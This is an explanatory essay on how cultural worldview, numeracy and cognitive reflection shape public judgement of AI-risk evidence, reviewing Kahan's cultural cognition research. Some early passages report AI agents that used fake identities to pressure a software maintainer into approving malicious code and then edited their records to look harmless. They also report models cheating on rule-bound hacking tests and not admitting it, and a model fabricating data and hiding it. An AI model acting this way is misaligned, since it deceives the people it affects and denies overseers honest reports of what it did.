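# How cultural worldview and reasoning ability shape public assessment of evidence on AI risk

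## What is at issue when people judge evidence about AI risk?

AI risk is the possible harm from artificial intelligence, which ranges from job loss and fraud to loss of human control and human extinction. People often draw different conclusions from the same evidence about these dangers. Social scientists have two broad explanations for such disagreements, both older than the public argument about AI. Some people may know more than others, or people's differing values may affect how they read the evidence.

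### What the term covers, and what counts as evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, sorts the risks into three groups. Malicious use includes scams, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Malfunctions range from invented facts to "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks come from wide use of the technology and include job losses and the weakening of people's own judgement. Someone who fears losing a call centre job and someone who fears extinction would both tell a pollster that AI worries them, but they might agree on little else. The meaning of any finding about "AI risk" therefore depends on which harm the researchers asked about.

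The evidence is just as mixed, and some of it consists of incidents. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed in its *Incident Report* that AI agents (models that use tools and work through many steps by themselves) had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. The journalist Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model looked up the people who maintain a real software project, created fake online identities and pressed one of the maintainers to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

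That happened by accident, but researchers also test for such behaviour deliberately. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI gave models hacking tasks with rules and counted how often they broke the rules to reach the goal. Every model sometimes tried to cheat, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked. AISI's use of "cheating" does not necessarily imply an intention to deceive.

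Forecasts are another kind of evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. "Superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, gave a 70% chance, and members of the public gave 35%.

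People also have to judge expert testimony. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for halting the race to build AI far beyond human ability. Its evidence includes a 2023 statement in which hundreds of signatories called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of a 10–25% chance of civilisation-scale catastrophe.

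Finally, people judge arguments. Nobody has observed a catastrophic loss of control, so the case that one could happen depends on several steps. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a position in the world that gave them the chance. An experiment can support a single step of this case. In one that the review describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that its trainers did not intend. Experiments like this cannot establish whether much more capable systems will go wrong in a similar and dangerous way, so readers have to judge the argument.

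### Why the evidence leaves room for values

Much of the evidence about AI risk concerns events that have not happened. Bengio and colleagues find robust data on some harms, such as those from AI-generated media, but for others, especially those that depend on what future systems can do, they find modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. Forecasts of such events also depend on assumptions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A reader who doubts that progress will be rapid can therefore accept both estimates and worry much less than one who expects it.

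Values affect even how harm is measured. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments took no further measures. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. Putting these harms at the same level of severity was a value judgment, and the researchers concede that they may not be equivalent. They also say that their percentages summarise expert beliefs, not measured frequencies.

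Values have a legitimate role in decisions about AI risk, though it is easy to mistake for bias. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about what to do because they differ on which mistake is worse. Bias would enter if their values also changed their estimates of those probabilities.

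Experts also disagree, so widely that a layperson looking for one who shares their view can find one for almost any estimate. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, who is equally prominent, puts it at effectively zero. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists an estimate of about 50% for human extinction from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts it at 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows the technology. The typical estimate was lower than most of these in a larger sample, a 2023 survey cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The 1,321 AI researchers who answered a question about extinction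 or similarly severe and permanent loss of power gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a minority with high estimates must have pulled the average up.

Disagreement about jobs has a similar source. Bengio and colleagues say economists differ over how much work AI will displace partly because they make different assumptions about whether AI will one day do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people.

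Experts can also agree on what happened and disagree about what it means. Stokel-Walker asked two of them about the AISI incident. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute pointed out that the testers had built agents to hack, in a permissive setting: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." On this reading, talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the event. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, thought the incident should be taken extremely seriously, because models from several developers chose unauthorised routes even though the developers had a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to prevent it. Both readings fit the facts. AISI had turned on internet access, turned off safety filters and given some instructions that contained errors, but in some runs the agents overstepped when they could have finished the task properly.

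Most people cannot rerun the test, so they have to take somebody's word for the evidence. Even *Scientific American*, which published Stokel-Walker's article, could not get an interview with AISI. A reader's conclusion therefore depends on which institutions the reader trusts, and trust is low. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 82% of US voters agreed that technology executives cannot be trusted to regulate their own industry, and a British finding that 68% of adults had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. This distrust may extend to the evidence, since companies and governments produce much of it, but the questions were about regulation, and a person might distrust a ministry's rules but believe its test results.

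### The terms

A *cultural worldview* is a person's set of general preferences about how to order society. Researchers usually measure it on two scales. The hierarchy–egalitarianism scale runs from favouring ranked social roles to favouring equality between groups. The individualism–communitarianism scale runs from holding individuals responsible for their own welfare to holding society responsible for it. If a translator loses work to AI, a strong individualist might expect the translator to retrain, while a strong communitarian might expect the state to help.

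*Party identification* is a person's sense of belonging to a political party. A loyal supporter who has never thought about data centres may adopt the position of the party's candidate for governor. *Political ideology* is a person's general views about what government should do, which surveys usually record as a position between left and right or between liberal and conservative. Ideology often matches party, but the two can conflict. For example, a conservative who dislikes regulation might oppose licences for large AI models even if a Republican president proposed them.

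Two parts of reasoning skill matter most here. *Cognitive reflection* is the disposition to check a quick intuitive answer before accepting it. Someone shows it if they read that AI agents overstepped their limits in ten test runs, feel alarmed, and then stop to ask how many runs there were in total. *Numeracy* is the ability to understand and use numbers and probabilities. In the AISI incident, agents overstepped in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%, but a numerate reader would notice that the 122 runs involved seven models and that nine of the ten were Mythos 5 runs. If AISI had divided the runs evenly among the models, which is only an assumption, Mythos 5 would have overstepped in about half of its own.

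*Motivated reasoning* means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants, whether or not that conclusion is accurate. For example, an investor in an AI company might accept a reassuring safety study at a glance, then search an equally good but alarming one for errors.

*Polarisation* can mean either that opposed groups hold different beliefs or that the gap between their beliefs is growing, and writers switch between the two meanings. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports an October 2026 poll in which about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said that AI is developing too fast. The poll shows a gap, but a single poll cannot show whether the gap is growing.

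### Lack of knowledge, or a difference in values

The first explanation of public disagreement is the *deficit model*, which holds that people disagree with experts and with one another because they lack knowledge, and that the disagreement should shrink as they learn. Much science communication rests on this model, though scholars have doubted it for decades. Ziman (1991), in *Public understanding of science*, wrote that a simple deficit model could not explain many results from a research programme on the subject, because the importance of formal scientific knowledge depends so much on the situation. In an essay, Simis (2016) asks why the model survives and suggests that scientists' training leads them to believe that the public takes in information rationally. But critics can go too far in rejecting the model. Sturgis and Allum (2004), in *Science in society*, tested it and its rival together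 on survey data and found that knowledge clearly mattered to attitudes.

AI enthusiasts and safety researchers can both use the deficit model. An enthusiast can say that people fear AI because they do not understand it, and a safety researcher can say that people are calm for the same reason. Each has some evidence. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed surveys, mostly American and British, and concluded that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic, though they can also be more concerned about certain risks. Among AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that those least familiar with AI safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. Neither finding shows that learning changed anyone's mind. People who already like AI may use it and read about it more, and experts who already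 worry about catastrophe have a reason to study safety.

The second explanation is that people disagree because they want different things, so more information may not narrow the gap. The best-known version is the theory of cultural cognition, which holds that people form beliefs about risk that fit the values of their groups. Both explanations can be partly true of the same people, and even of the same belief, and a survey that finds a gap between two groups does not by itself favour either.

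### Three questions to keep apart

It helps to ask separately whether groups differ in their opinions about AI, whether they weigh the same evidence differently, and whether reasoning skill changes either difference.

Suppose a laboratory reports that one of its models could not find data its testers had asked for, made the data up, and then tried to hide that it had done so. (OpenAI disclosed a case much like this in September 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI shares new cases of 'concerning behaviour' in its AI*.) Two people read the report: Marta, an individualist who owns a small haulage firm, and Owen, a communitarian who organises warehouse workers. Before reading it, Marta puts the chance that people will lose control of AI this century at 10%, and Owen puts it at 50%. This difference in opinion does not by itself show how either of them treats evidence.

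Now suppose that both consider such a report three times as likely to appear in a world where AI is heading out of control as in one where it is not. By the rules of probability, each should multiply their odds that AI is heading out of control by three. Marta's odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, or from 10% to 25%, and Owen's rise from 1:1 to 3:1, or from 50% to 75%. The gap between them grows from 40 percentage points to 50, although they gave the report the same weight. Someone who saw only their opinions before and after might wrongly accuse one or both of bias.

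Marta might instead weigh the evidence in a biased way. Suppose she dismisses the report because the test was artificial. That could be a fair objection, close to the one Mitchell made about the AISI incident. But if she would have called the same test by the same laboratory good science had the model admitted at once what it did, she is holding the evidence to two standards. This is the usual first sign of motivated reasoning, though people can also have honest grounds for doubting a result that surprises them. Owen could make the same mistake by accepting an alarming test that he would have criticized if its result had been reassuring.

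Suppose both readers are good with numbers. Marta notices that the laboratory gives one case and no total, so the behaviour could be very rare. Owen notices that testers can report only the deceptions they catch, a limit AISI acknowledges when it calls its own figures on cheating lower bounds. Both are right. Their skill may bring them closer together if each also finds the other's point, but if each looks only for the point that suits them, it will leave them further apart than two careless readers would have been.

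## Why would a person's values affect what they think is dangerous?

An American who denies that people are warming the climate probably also thinks that nuclear power is safe and wants fewer restrictions on guns. It is odd that these views go together, because the facts behind them are almost unrelated. Christiansen and Hallsson (2017), in *Democratic Decision Making and the Psychology of Risk*, argue that poor reasoning does not explain the pattern well. They cite a 2016 survey in which 79% of liberal Democrats but only 15% of conservative Republicans accepted that human activity causes global warming. If conservatives simply reasoned worse, they should disagree with scientists on every subject, but they do not disagree about the safety of nuclear power. The best-known alternative explanation began in anthropology.

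### From taboo to risk

The anthropologist Mary Douglas noticed, in studying beliefs about pollution and taboo, that communities use ideas of danger to regulate behavior. In Deuteronomy, breaking God's commandments brings fever, blight and mildew, so a believer whose crops rot has reason to suspect that someone has sinned. Kahan describes in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* how Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky extended this idea to modern technology in *Risk and Culture* (1982). They claimed that people who share a way of life notice dangers from conduct they disapprove of and overlook dangers from conduct they depend on. On this view, people who argue about the risks of a power station are partly disagreeing about how society should ideally be organized.

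Douglas sorted ways of life along two dimensions. "Group" is how much people depend on one another. When group is weak, people compete and fend for themselves, and when it is strong, they do many things together and value solidarity. "Grid" is how much sex, age, family or office determines what a person may do. Combining them gives four ways of life: individualism (weak group, low grid), egalitarianism (strong group, low grid), hierarchy (strong group, high grid) and fatalism (weak group, high grid). Some theorists add a fifth, the hermit, but disagree about where it falls on the two dimensions.

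Douglas and Wildavsky thought people hold these beliefs about danger because the beliefs support their way of life. Many social scientists distrust such explanations, which seem to treat a group as if it had needs and could act on them. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, worked with the psychologist Paul Slovic and others to replace that part of the theory with an explanation based on processes in individual minds. They called the result cultural cognition.

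Kahan's team also changed how worldviews are measured. Earlier surveys scored each way of life separately, and some people came out as both hierarchists and egalitarians, a combination the theory did not cover. Kahan used two scales instead, hierarchy–egalitarianism for grid and individualism–communitarianism for group, so that each person has one position on each.

### What each worldview should fear

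*Hierarchical individualists* can be expected to play down environmental and technological dangers. As individualists, they value commerce and industry, which the state would restrict if enough people thought them harmful. Because they are also hierarchists, they take a warning about industry as an accusation against the people in charge. Kahan's example is the cowboy in cigarette advertisements, who resents outside interference but runs his ranch by strict ranks and roles. He would not be concerned about the methane from his cattle, but he might worry a good deal that social deviance threatens order.

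*Egalitarian communitarians* can be expected to fear climate change, nuclear waste and air pollution. They see commerce as a source of unjust inequality and a symbol of selfishness, and evidence that it is harmful would justify restricting it. They should worry less about a compulsory vaccine, because they approve of collective measures to protect health.

Kahan writes much less about the other two worldviews, so a reader has to infer their fears from the theory. *Hierarchical communitarians* would probably fear conduct that breaks traditional roles or puts the self before the community, such as sexual freedom. *Egalitarian individualists* would probably fear coercion, such as forced medical treatment, and doubt that unconventional private choices harm anyone. The two halves of these worldviews conflict on some issues. An egalitarian individualist distrusts industry but also dislikes regulation,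 so their view of air pollution is hard to predict.

### How values could shape beliefs

Kahan proposes several psychological mechanisms. The most basic is *identity-protective cognition*, motivated reasoning aimed at keeping one's standing in a valued group. People get practical help, friendship and self-respect from their groups. They can lose some of this by holding a belief the group rejects, so they drift towards the group's view without noticing.

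Kahan's main evidence for this mechanism comes from his explanation of the "white male effect", the tendency of white men in the United States to rate most dangers lower than women and minorities do. If identity protection causes the effect, it should be strongest among men whose status depends on the activities under criticism. In a survey of 1,800 US residents, Kahan's team found that hierarchical white men were extremely sceptical of environmental risks. The remaining differences by race and sex disappeared once the researchers accounted for worldview, in an analysis that also controlled for income, education and political ideology. A survey can show only that this pattern fits the theory, not what motivated the respondents.

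People also engage in *biased assimilation*, meaning they readily accept evidence that fits their views and look for faults in the rest, so two groups can read the same balanced material and move further apart. Kahan and colleagues tested this in an experiment with about 1,850 participants. They chose nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms, because about 80% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it. Using a statistical model, they estimated that among participants who received no information, 61% of both hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians expected more benefit than risk. Among those who read balanced arguments, the estimates were 86% for hierarchical individualists and 23% for egalitarian communitarians. Since few participants had an existing opinion to defend, their broader values must have guided how they read the arguments.

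In the same study, people who already knew about nanotechnology liked it. They also rated guns, nuclear power and mad cow disease as low risks, which reading about nanotechnology could hardly have caused. Hierarchical individualists were more likely to have taken an interest in nanotechnology, so its popularity among people who knew about it is weak evidence for the deficit model's claim that learning reassures people.

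Values also affect whom people trust. Kahan suggests that people consider experts more knowledgeable and honest when those experts seem to share their values. An experiment with 1,500 Americans tested this using the vaccine against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. Some participants read arguments for and against the vaccine from invented experts, whose photographs and book titles hinted at their values. When each expert took the side participants would expect, hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians disagreed more about the vaccine's safety. The gap shrank when the expert who shared a participant's values made the unwelcome argument and the other expert made the welcome one. It was also smaller than when experts took the expected sides if both experts were equally close to the participant's values or equally far from them.

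Finally, people may more easily remember cases that fit their values. An event seems more likely when examples of it come readily to mind, which psychologists call the availability effect. Kahan adds that values influence which examples people notice and what they conclude from them. After a school shooting, some people become more worried about private gun ownership, and others about laws that stop citizens from carrying guns to defend themselves.

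### Who counts as an expert?

If memory works this way, people should also remember the experts who agree with them and forget the others. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) tested part of this process in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*. They asked each participant to imagine a friend who planned to buy a book about climate change, nuclear waste or carrying concealed handguns, and who wanted to know whether the author was a "knowledgeable and trustworthy expert". Participants saw the author's photograph and CV, then read an extract from the book. The author of the book on nuclear waste, for example, was "Oliver Roberts", a professor of nuclear engineering at Berkeley and member of the National Academy of Sciences with a doctorate from Princeton. Participants were randomly assigned one of two extracts, in which Roberts wrote either that deep burial made nuclear waste safe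 or that it put people at risk.

Participants were far more likely to accept the author as an expert when he took the position that suited their worldview, even though his CV was the same in both versions. This held for all three topics.

They also asked a large representative sample of US adults what most scientists believed. Egalitarian communitarians and hierarchical individualists gave very different answers on climate change, nuclear waste and guns. Each group tended to misjudge what scientists thought wherever a report by the National Academy of Sciences went against the group's usual position, which suggests that both groups care what scientists think.

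The participants were not necessarily irrational. A person who has good reason to think that the Earth is round can fairly doubt the competence of even a well-qualified geographer who says it is flat. Some participants may have reasoned like this about nuclear waste. But the experiment shows how a disagreement can persist, because people who discount each expert who contradicts them will never notice that most experts disagree with them.

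### The same evidence with a different remedy

Kahan's theory also predicts that people will judge evidence by what it seems to require of them. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues tested this in *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, whose final version appeared in 2015 as *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*. They recruited about 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England, and had them all read the same scientific article, which the researchers had assembled from real papers. It reported that carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere more slowly than scientists had thought, so planned limits on emissions would not prevent a series of disasters.

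Before reading the article, each participant read one of three news stories. In one, scientists who had not worked on the study responded to it by calling for stricter limits on emissions. In another, the scientists called for investment in geoengineering, meaning large-scale technology to offset warming, such as machines that remove carbon from the air. The control group read a story about paying for traffic lights. Participants then said how convincing they found the study, whether its computer models were reliable and whether its authors were biased.

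Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians disagreed more about the quality of the study after the story on emission limits than after the story on geoengineering, even though the remedy other scientists prefer has no bearing on how fast carbon dioxide leaves the air. After the geoengineering story, hierarchical individualists rated the study 0.17 points higher on a standardised scale, and egalitarian communitarians rated it 0.20 points lower. The effect appeared in both countries and was larger in the United States.

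These shifts are small, and they show less about how to reduce polarisation than the researchers hoped. Polarisation after the geoengineering story was about the same as in the control group, and the two groups' beliefs about climate change itself stayed about as far apart in all three conditions. In an earlier experiment with 500 people, the friendly remedy was nuclear power. Hierarchists and individualists believed the climate findings more when scientists recommended nuclear power than when they recommended pollution controls, but those who read nothing about climate were the least sceptical. Kahan and colleagues reply that a control group has no counterpart in real life, where people nearly always hear about climate change together with some proposal for dealing with it. That is a fair answer, but the study is still better evidence that a hostile message increases polarisation than that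 a friendly one reduces it.

The narrower gap was also not clearly an improvement. It came partly from egalitarian communitarians trusting the study less, which is a change for the worse if the study was sound. Kahan and colleagues do not count this as a failure, since their aim was to make people consider evidence openly, whatever they concluded. The experiment did provide evidence against the popular worry that hope of a technical fix makes people complacent. Participants who read about geoengineering were slightly more concerned about climate change than the control group.

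Kahan concludes that communicators should present evidence in ways that do not threaten any group's values. Persson, Sahlin and Wallin (2015), in *Climate change, values, and the cultural cognition thesis*, consider this advice ethically risky because, taken to an extreme, it could require misleading people about the science to avoid upsetting them. They are sure Kahan does not want that, but they think his advice does little to discourage it.

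### Sensible for one person, harmful for everyone

Kahan and colleagues argue that it can be rational for individuals to judge risks the way their group does. One person's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate or on that person's exposure to it, but it can greatly affect their relations with friends, relatives and colleagues. Anyone who weighs these consequences will do better to share the group's view, whether or not it is true.

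When everyone does this, the public splits over the facts, and governments are slower to act on the best evidence about polluted air, unsafe food or foreign attack. That harms people of every worldview. *What is the “science of science communication”?* traces such conflict to individual freedom and cultural pluralism, so a free society cannot expect to remove the cause.

The argument works only for beliefs that have little practical effect on the person who holds them. It fits climate change better than the HPV vaccine, because a parent who is wrong about the vaccine may leave a daughter unprotected. People hold both kinds of belief about AI risk. A voter's opinion about whether AI will cause human extinction will hardly change the chance of it, but an accountant's opinion about whether AI will replace accountants could affect their choice of career. If the argument is right, identity should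 distort the voter's opinion more easily than the accountant's.

Even then, views on AI risk would first have to become a mark of group loyalty, which happens with few subjects. Kahan and colleagues call the cases where it does happen "pathological". They point out that people have never divided by worldview over the side-effects of antibiotics or the possible link between mobile phones and tumours, and that most people follow the best available evidence on such questions.

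### How well does the theory hold up?

Outside the United States, worldviews often explain little. *Truth over identity?* (2022) tested the theory on 44,378 people in 21 European countries, Russia and Israel. People with more egalitarian and communitarian values were more concerned about climate change, as the theory predicts, but the correlations were weak, ranging from 0.01 to 0.13, where 1 would be a perfect match. Cultural cognition, broadly defined, accounted for 3.82% of the variation in beliefs about climate change, 2.09% in policy preferences and 0.62% in behavior.

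Bašnáková, Valuš and Masaryk (2023), in *How Risky is Helping Refugees?*, ran an experiment with 1,004 Slovak adults during the 2015 refugee crisis. Half of them read balanced arguments about accepting refugees and about compulsory measles vaccination. The arguments had no effect, although Kahan's account predicts that they would make people with different values disagree more. On a six-point scale, the average perceived risk from refugees was 4.88 whether or not people had read the arguments. Worldview did matter, but the best statistical models, which also included people's sense of how much they knew, explained only about 13% of the differences in perceived risk. Fear of refugees alone explained 44%.

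Kahan's partial reply is that the scales were written for Americans, and in Slovakia the translated questions split into three attitudes instead of two. He had expected something like this, since a Swede will not read a statement about "welfare cheats" as an American does, and he thought researchers should write new questions for each country. Bašnáková and colleagues add that their participants had probably heard all the arguments before, and that the arguments in their study, unlike those in Kahan's HPV experiment, did not echo the worldview scales. No single trait explains much about most opinions, but Kahan reports that in American studies worldview explained more than education, income, personality or ideology. The theory is not limited to Americans, since the English participants in the geoengineering experiment answered the same kind of questions and were clearly polarised. The likeliest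 reading is that worldview has a real influence, which varies greatly with the country and the issue.

That reading makes the theory harder to refute, which is part of a wider worry that the theory is circular. Suppose a survey asks whether the government interferes too much and then asks whether air pollution is dangerous. People who hate regulation may answer both questions with regulation in mind, and the correlation would then show only that their answers are consistent. One early scale for egalitarianism included a statement that technological growth hinders sharing and brotherhood, so it was bound to predict distrust of technology.

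*Cultural vs. ideological cognition, part 3*, a post on the website of Kahan's research group, answers that the survey questions are only indicators of a hidden disposition, as a cough and a temperature are indicators of an infection. The hypothesis is that this disposition produces people's views of particular risks. This does not settle which way the influence runs, and Persson and colleagues argue that beliefs shape values too. For example, Norwegians value *friluftsliv*, or open-air living, partly because they think it is healthy and encourages care for nature, and evidence against those beliefs might weaken the value. The experiments are a better defence because, when researchers assign news stories at random, a difference in how people rate the same study cannot come from overlapping survey questions.

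Another kind of circularity is harder to avoid. Individualists tended to see the HPV vaccine as risky, and Kahan explains this by their dislike of state health programmes. If they had welcomed it, he could have explained that just as well by their admiration for private industry. Kahan accepts that what an issue means to a group depends on history, and sees no reason why hierarchists in England and America should agree about guns. The theory therefore cannot predict which side a group will take on a new technology until somebody works out what the technology means to that group. The nanotechnology experiment avoided this circularity because the researchers predicted the split before most people had an opinion.

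Traditional cultural theorists object that Kahan leaves out fatalism. In Douglas's scheme, people with weak group ties and a rigid social position should feel that trying to reduce risk is futile. Kahan puts hierarchical individualists in that category instead. He defends the omission on pragmatic grounds, saying that fatalism looks more like a personality trait than a shared way of life and that Wildavsky also left it out of later work. Even if he is right, his scales cannot identify people who think a danger is serious but that nothing can be done about it. For AI, this could be an important group.

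Other critics accept that values matter but deny that they compete with ordinary explanations. Kahan and Carpenter had written that "bounded rationality", the idea that people misjudge climate change because they rely on mental shortcuts, had turned out to be untrue. In a letter to *Nature Climate Change*, *Culture versus cognition is a false dilemma*, van der Linden, Maibach, Cook and five colleagues (2017) replied that motivated reasoning is itself a mental shortcut. They also pointed to studies in which people who learned how widely scientists agree on climate change became less divided by worldview. If so, facts can influence people even on a polarised subject. Kahan and Carpenter answered that the US National Academy of Sciences had called the deficit model wrong.

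Christiansen and Hallsson disagree with van der Linden on one point, because they think motivated reasoning is often slow and deliberate rather than a shortcut, as when someone works hard to find the flaw in an unwelcome study. They still see merit in both theories, and think cultural cognition plays a part in most risk disputes that become political. The theories lead to different predictions about careful thinkers. If shortcuts cause the disagreement, people who think harder should agree more, but if people use deliberate reasoning to defend their group, thinking harder could make them disagree more.

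## How can biased judgement be measured and told apart from reasonable disagreement?

To find out whether careful thinkers agree more or less than other people do, researchers have to measure how carefully people think and decide which answers count as biased. The second task is much harder, because two people can judge the same report fairly and still disagree more after reading it.

### Measuring values and reasoning skill

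Kahan's worldview scales consist of statements to agree or disagree with. Someone who agrees that "the government interferes far too much in our everyday lives" scores as more individualist, and someone who agrees that the country has gone too far in pushing equal rights scores as more hierarchical. Such statements overlap with the opinions they are meant to explain. This is a particular problem with AI, because a person who says the government interferes too much has already partly answered any question about regulating it.

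The Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005, consists of problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. The original test has only three problems, and many regular survey-takers have already seen them. It also requires some arithmetic, so a low score may come from weak maths rather than a failure to check the first answer that came to mind.

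Numeracy tests measure mathematical skill more directly. A typical question is how many even numbers to expect from 1,000 rolls of a fair die (500). But taking the test may change how people behave afterwards. Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2022), in *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*, gave about 3,000 Americans six numeracy questions either before or after a table of data about mask mandates. People who saw the table first read it more accurately if it suited their politics. Political fit made no difference among those who answered the questions first, perhaps because the questions had prompted them to calculate.

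Kahan's *Ordinary Science Intelligence* assessment combines numeracy and reflection problems with questions of fact, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses. Because it measures both knowledge and reasoning, nobody can tell which is responsible if high scorers differ from low scorers. The choice of facts also affects what the test measures. Many religious Americans know what biologists say about evolution and reject it, so a question about evolution would partly measure faith.

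Scales of *actively open-minded thinking* measure whether people believe in considering evidence against their own views. Stanovich and Toplak, in *Trust and Contested Beliefs*, give an early item: "People should always take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs." Liberals score higher on these scales than conservatives. The word "belief" inflates the difference, possibly because religious people take it to mean their faith, but a correlation of 0.20 to 0.40 between liberalism and scores remains in versions without the word. To check whether the scale simply measures liberalism, Stanovich and Toplak used claims that appeal to liberals, including the claim that Donald Trump's campaign staged the July 2024 attempt to assassinate him. Liberals were more likely to believe it (a correlation of 0.34), but people who scored high on open-mindedness were less likely to (−0.15),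 so the scale must measure something else as well.

People may also overstate their openness to evidence. *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2020) used an eight-item version of the scale. In the first of its three studies, only 19% of participants scored at or below the midpoint, so most claimed to be open to evidence. The scores also predicted Democrats' beliefs better than Republicans', which complicates any comparison between the parties.

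Kahan often measures perceived danger with a single question, which he calls the "industrial strength" risk perception measure. People rate how much risk something poses to human health, safety or prosperity, from none to extremely high. His research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, has used it for subjects as different as fracking and pornography. The question is quick and captures a general feeling, but it combines how likely people think a harm is with how bad they think it would be. It also doesn't specify a harm, so a high rating for AI could reflect fear of losing a job or fear of human extinction.

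### Different questions about AI

Surveys about AI rarely use the same question twice. Dreksler and colleagues drew on a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023, and they warn that results depend heavily on wording, sampling and timing. They also distinguish what people think about AI from how they feel and what they do.

Suppose that Democrats and Republicans both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% on average. Pollsters who asked for this probability would find no gap between the parties. If they asked whether the government should regulate AI, they might find a large one, because Republicans may distrust regulators more. A newspaper could then truthfully report that the parties are divided over AI, even though the division came from their views of government.

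A question about whether AI will do more good than harm could also split these voters. If Republicans expect more economic growth from AI than Democrats do, more of them will say that the benefits outweigh the risks, even though both groups see the same danger. The question "How concerned are you about AI?" has the opposite problem. Democrats worried about discrimination and Republicans worried about censorship could both answer "very", and the poll would not show their disagreement.

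Of the four questions, the one about probability is the best for studying bias because it is the only one directly about a fact that evidence could support or undermine. But it is hard to answer, and people who have no idea often say 50%. If enough people in both parties do this, a real gap between the parties' other respondents will look smaller than it is.

### When fair and biased readers give the same answer

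Kahan defines fair judgement by comparison with Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A ratio of one means the evidence doesn't help decide whether the claim is true, and a large ratio means it strongly supports the claim.

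Marta, the haulage owner, and Owen, the union organiser, both assigned a ratio of three to the report that an AI model had invented data and hidden it. The last row of the table shows what happens if Marta distrusts the laboratory instead.

| Reader | Belief before | Likelihood ratio | Odds after | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owen | 50% | 3 | 3:1 | 75% |
| Marta | 10% | 3 | 3:9 | 25% |
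| Marta, distrusting the laboratory | 10% | 1.2 | 1.2:9 | about 12% |

The gap between them starts at 40 percentage points. It grows to 50 if they give the report the same weight, and to 63 if Marta distrusts the laboratory.

Marta could reasonably arrive at 1.2. Suppose she thinks an honest laboratory would publish such a report 60% of the time if AI is heading out of control and 20% of the time if it is not, which gives the ratio of three. But she thinks there is only a one-in-three chance that this laboratory is honest. If it isn't, she thinks it wants attention and would publish such a report 90% of the time whatever the truth. Overall, she expects the report 80% of the time if the danger is real and about 67% of the time if it is not, a ratio of 1.2.

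Marta may distrust the laboratory because she has watched AI companies exaggerate for years, which is reasonable, or because its finding might lead to rules that would cost her firm money, which is motivated reasoning. She tells the researcher 12% in both cases. Social scientists call this an *identification problem*, because two explanations predict the same data. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, point out that even recording someone's beliefs before and after they see the evidence doesn't solve it. A researcher would also need to know what the evidence meant to that person, and real political information rarely comes with a known likelihood ratio.

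Kahan criticises studies that treat stubbornness as proof of bias. A person who begins very sure of something can take contrary evidence seriously and still be fairly sure afterwards. People who have heard an argument many times may also give it a likelihood ratio of one, meaning that it doesn't change their view, when a researcher presents it again, because they have already taken it into account.

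### Switching the conclusion

Researchers often look for bias by keeping a study's method the same and changing only its result. If people rate the method more highly when they like the result, they seem to be applying a double standard. The experiment with the invented nuclear expert Oliver Roberts worked this way.

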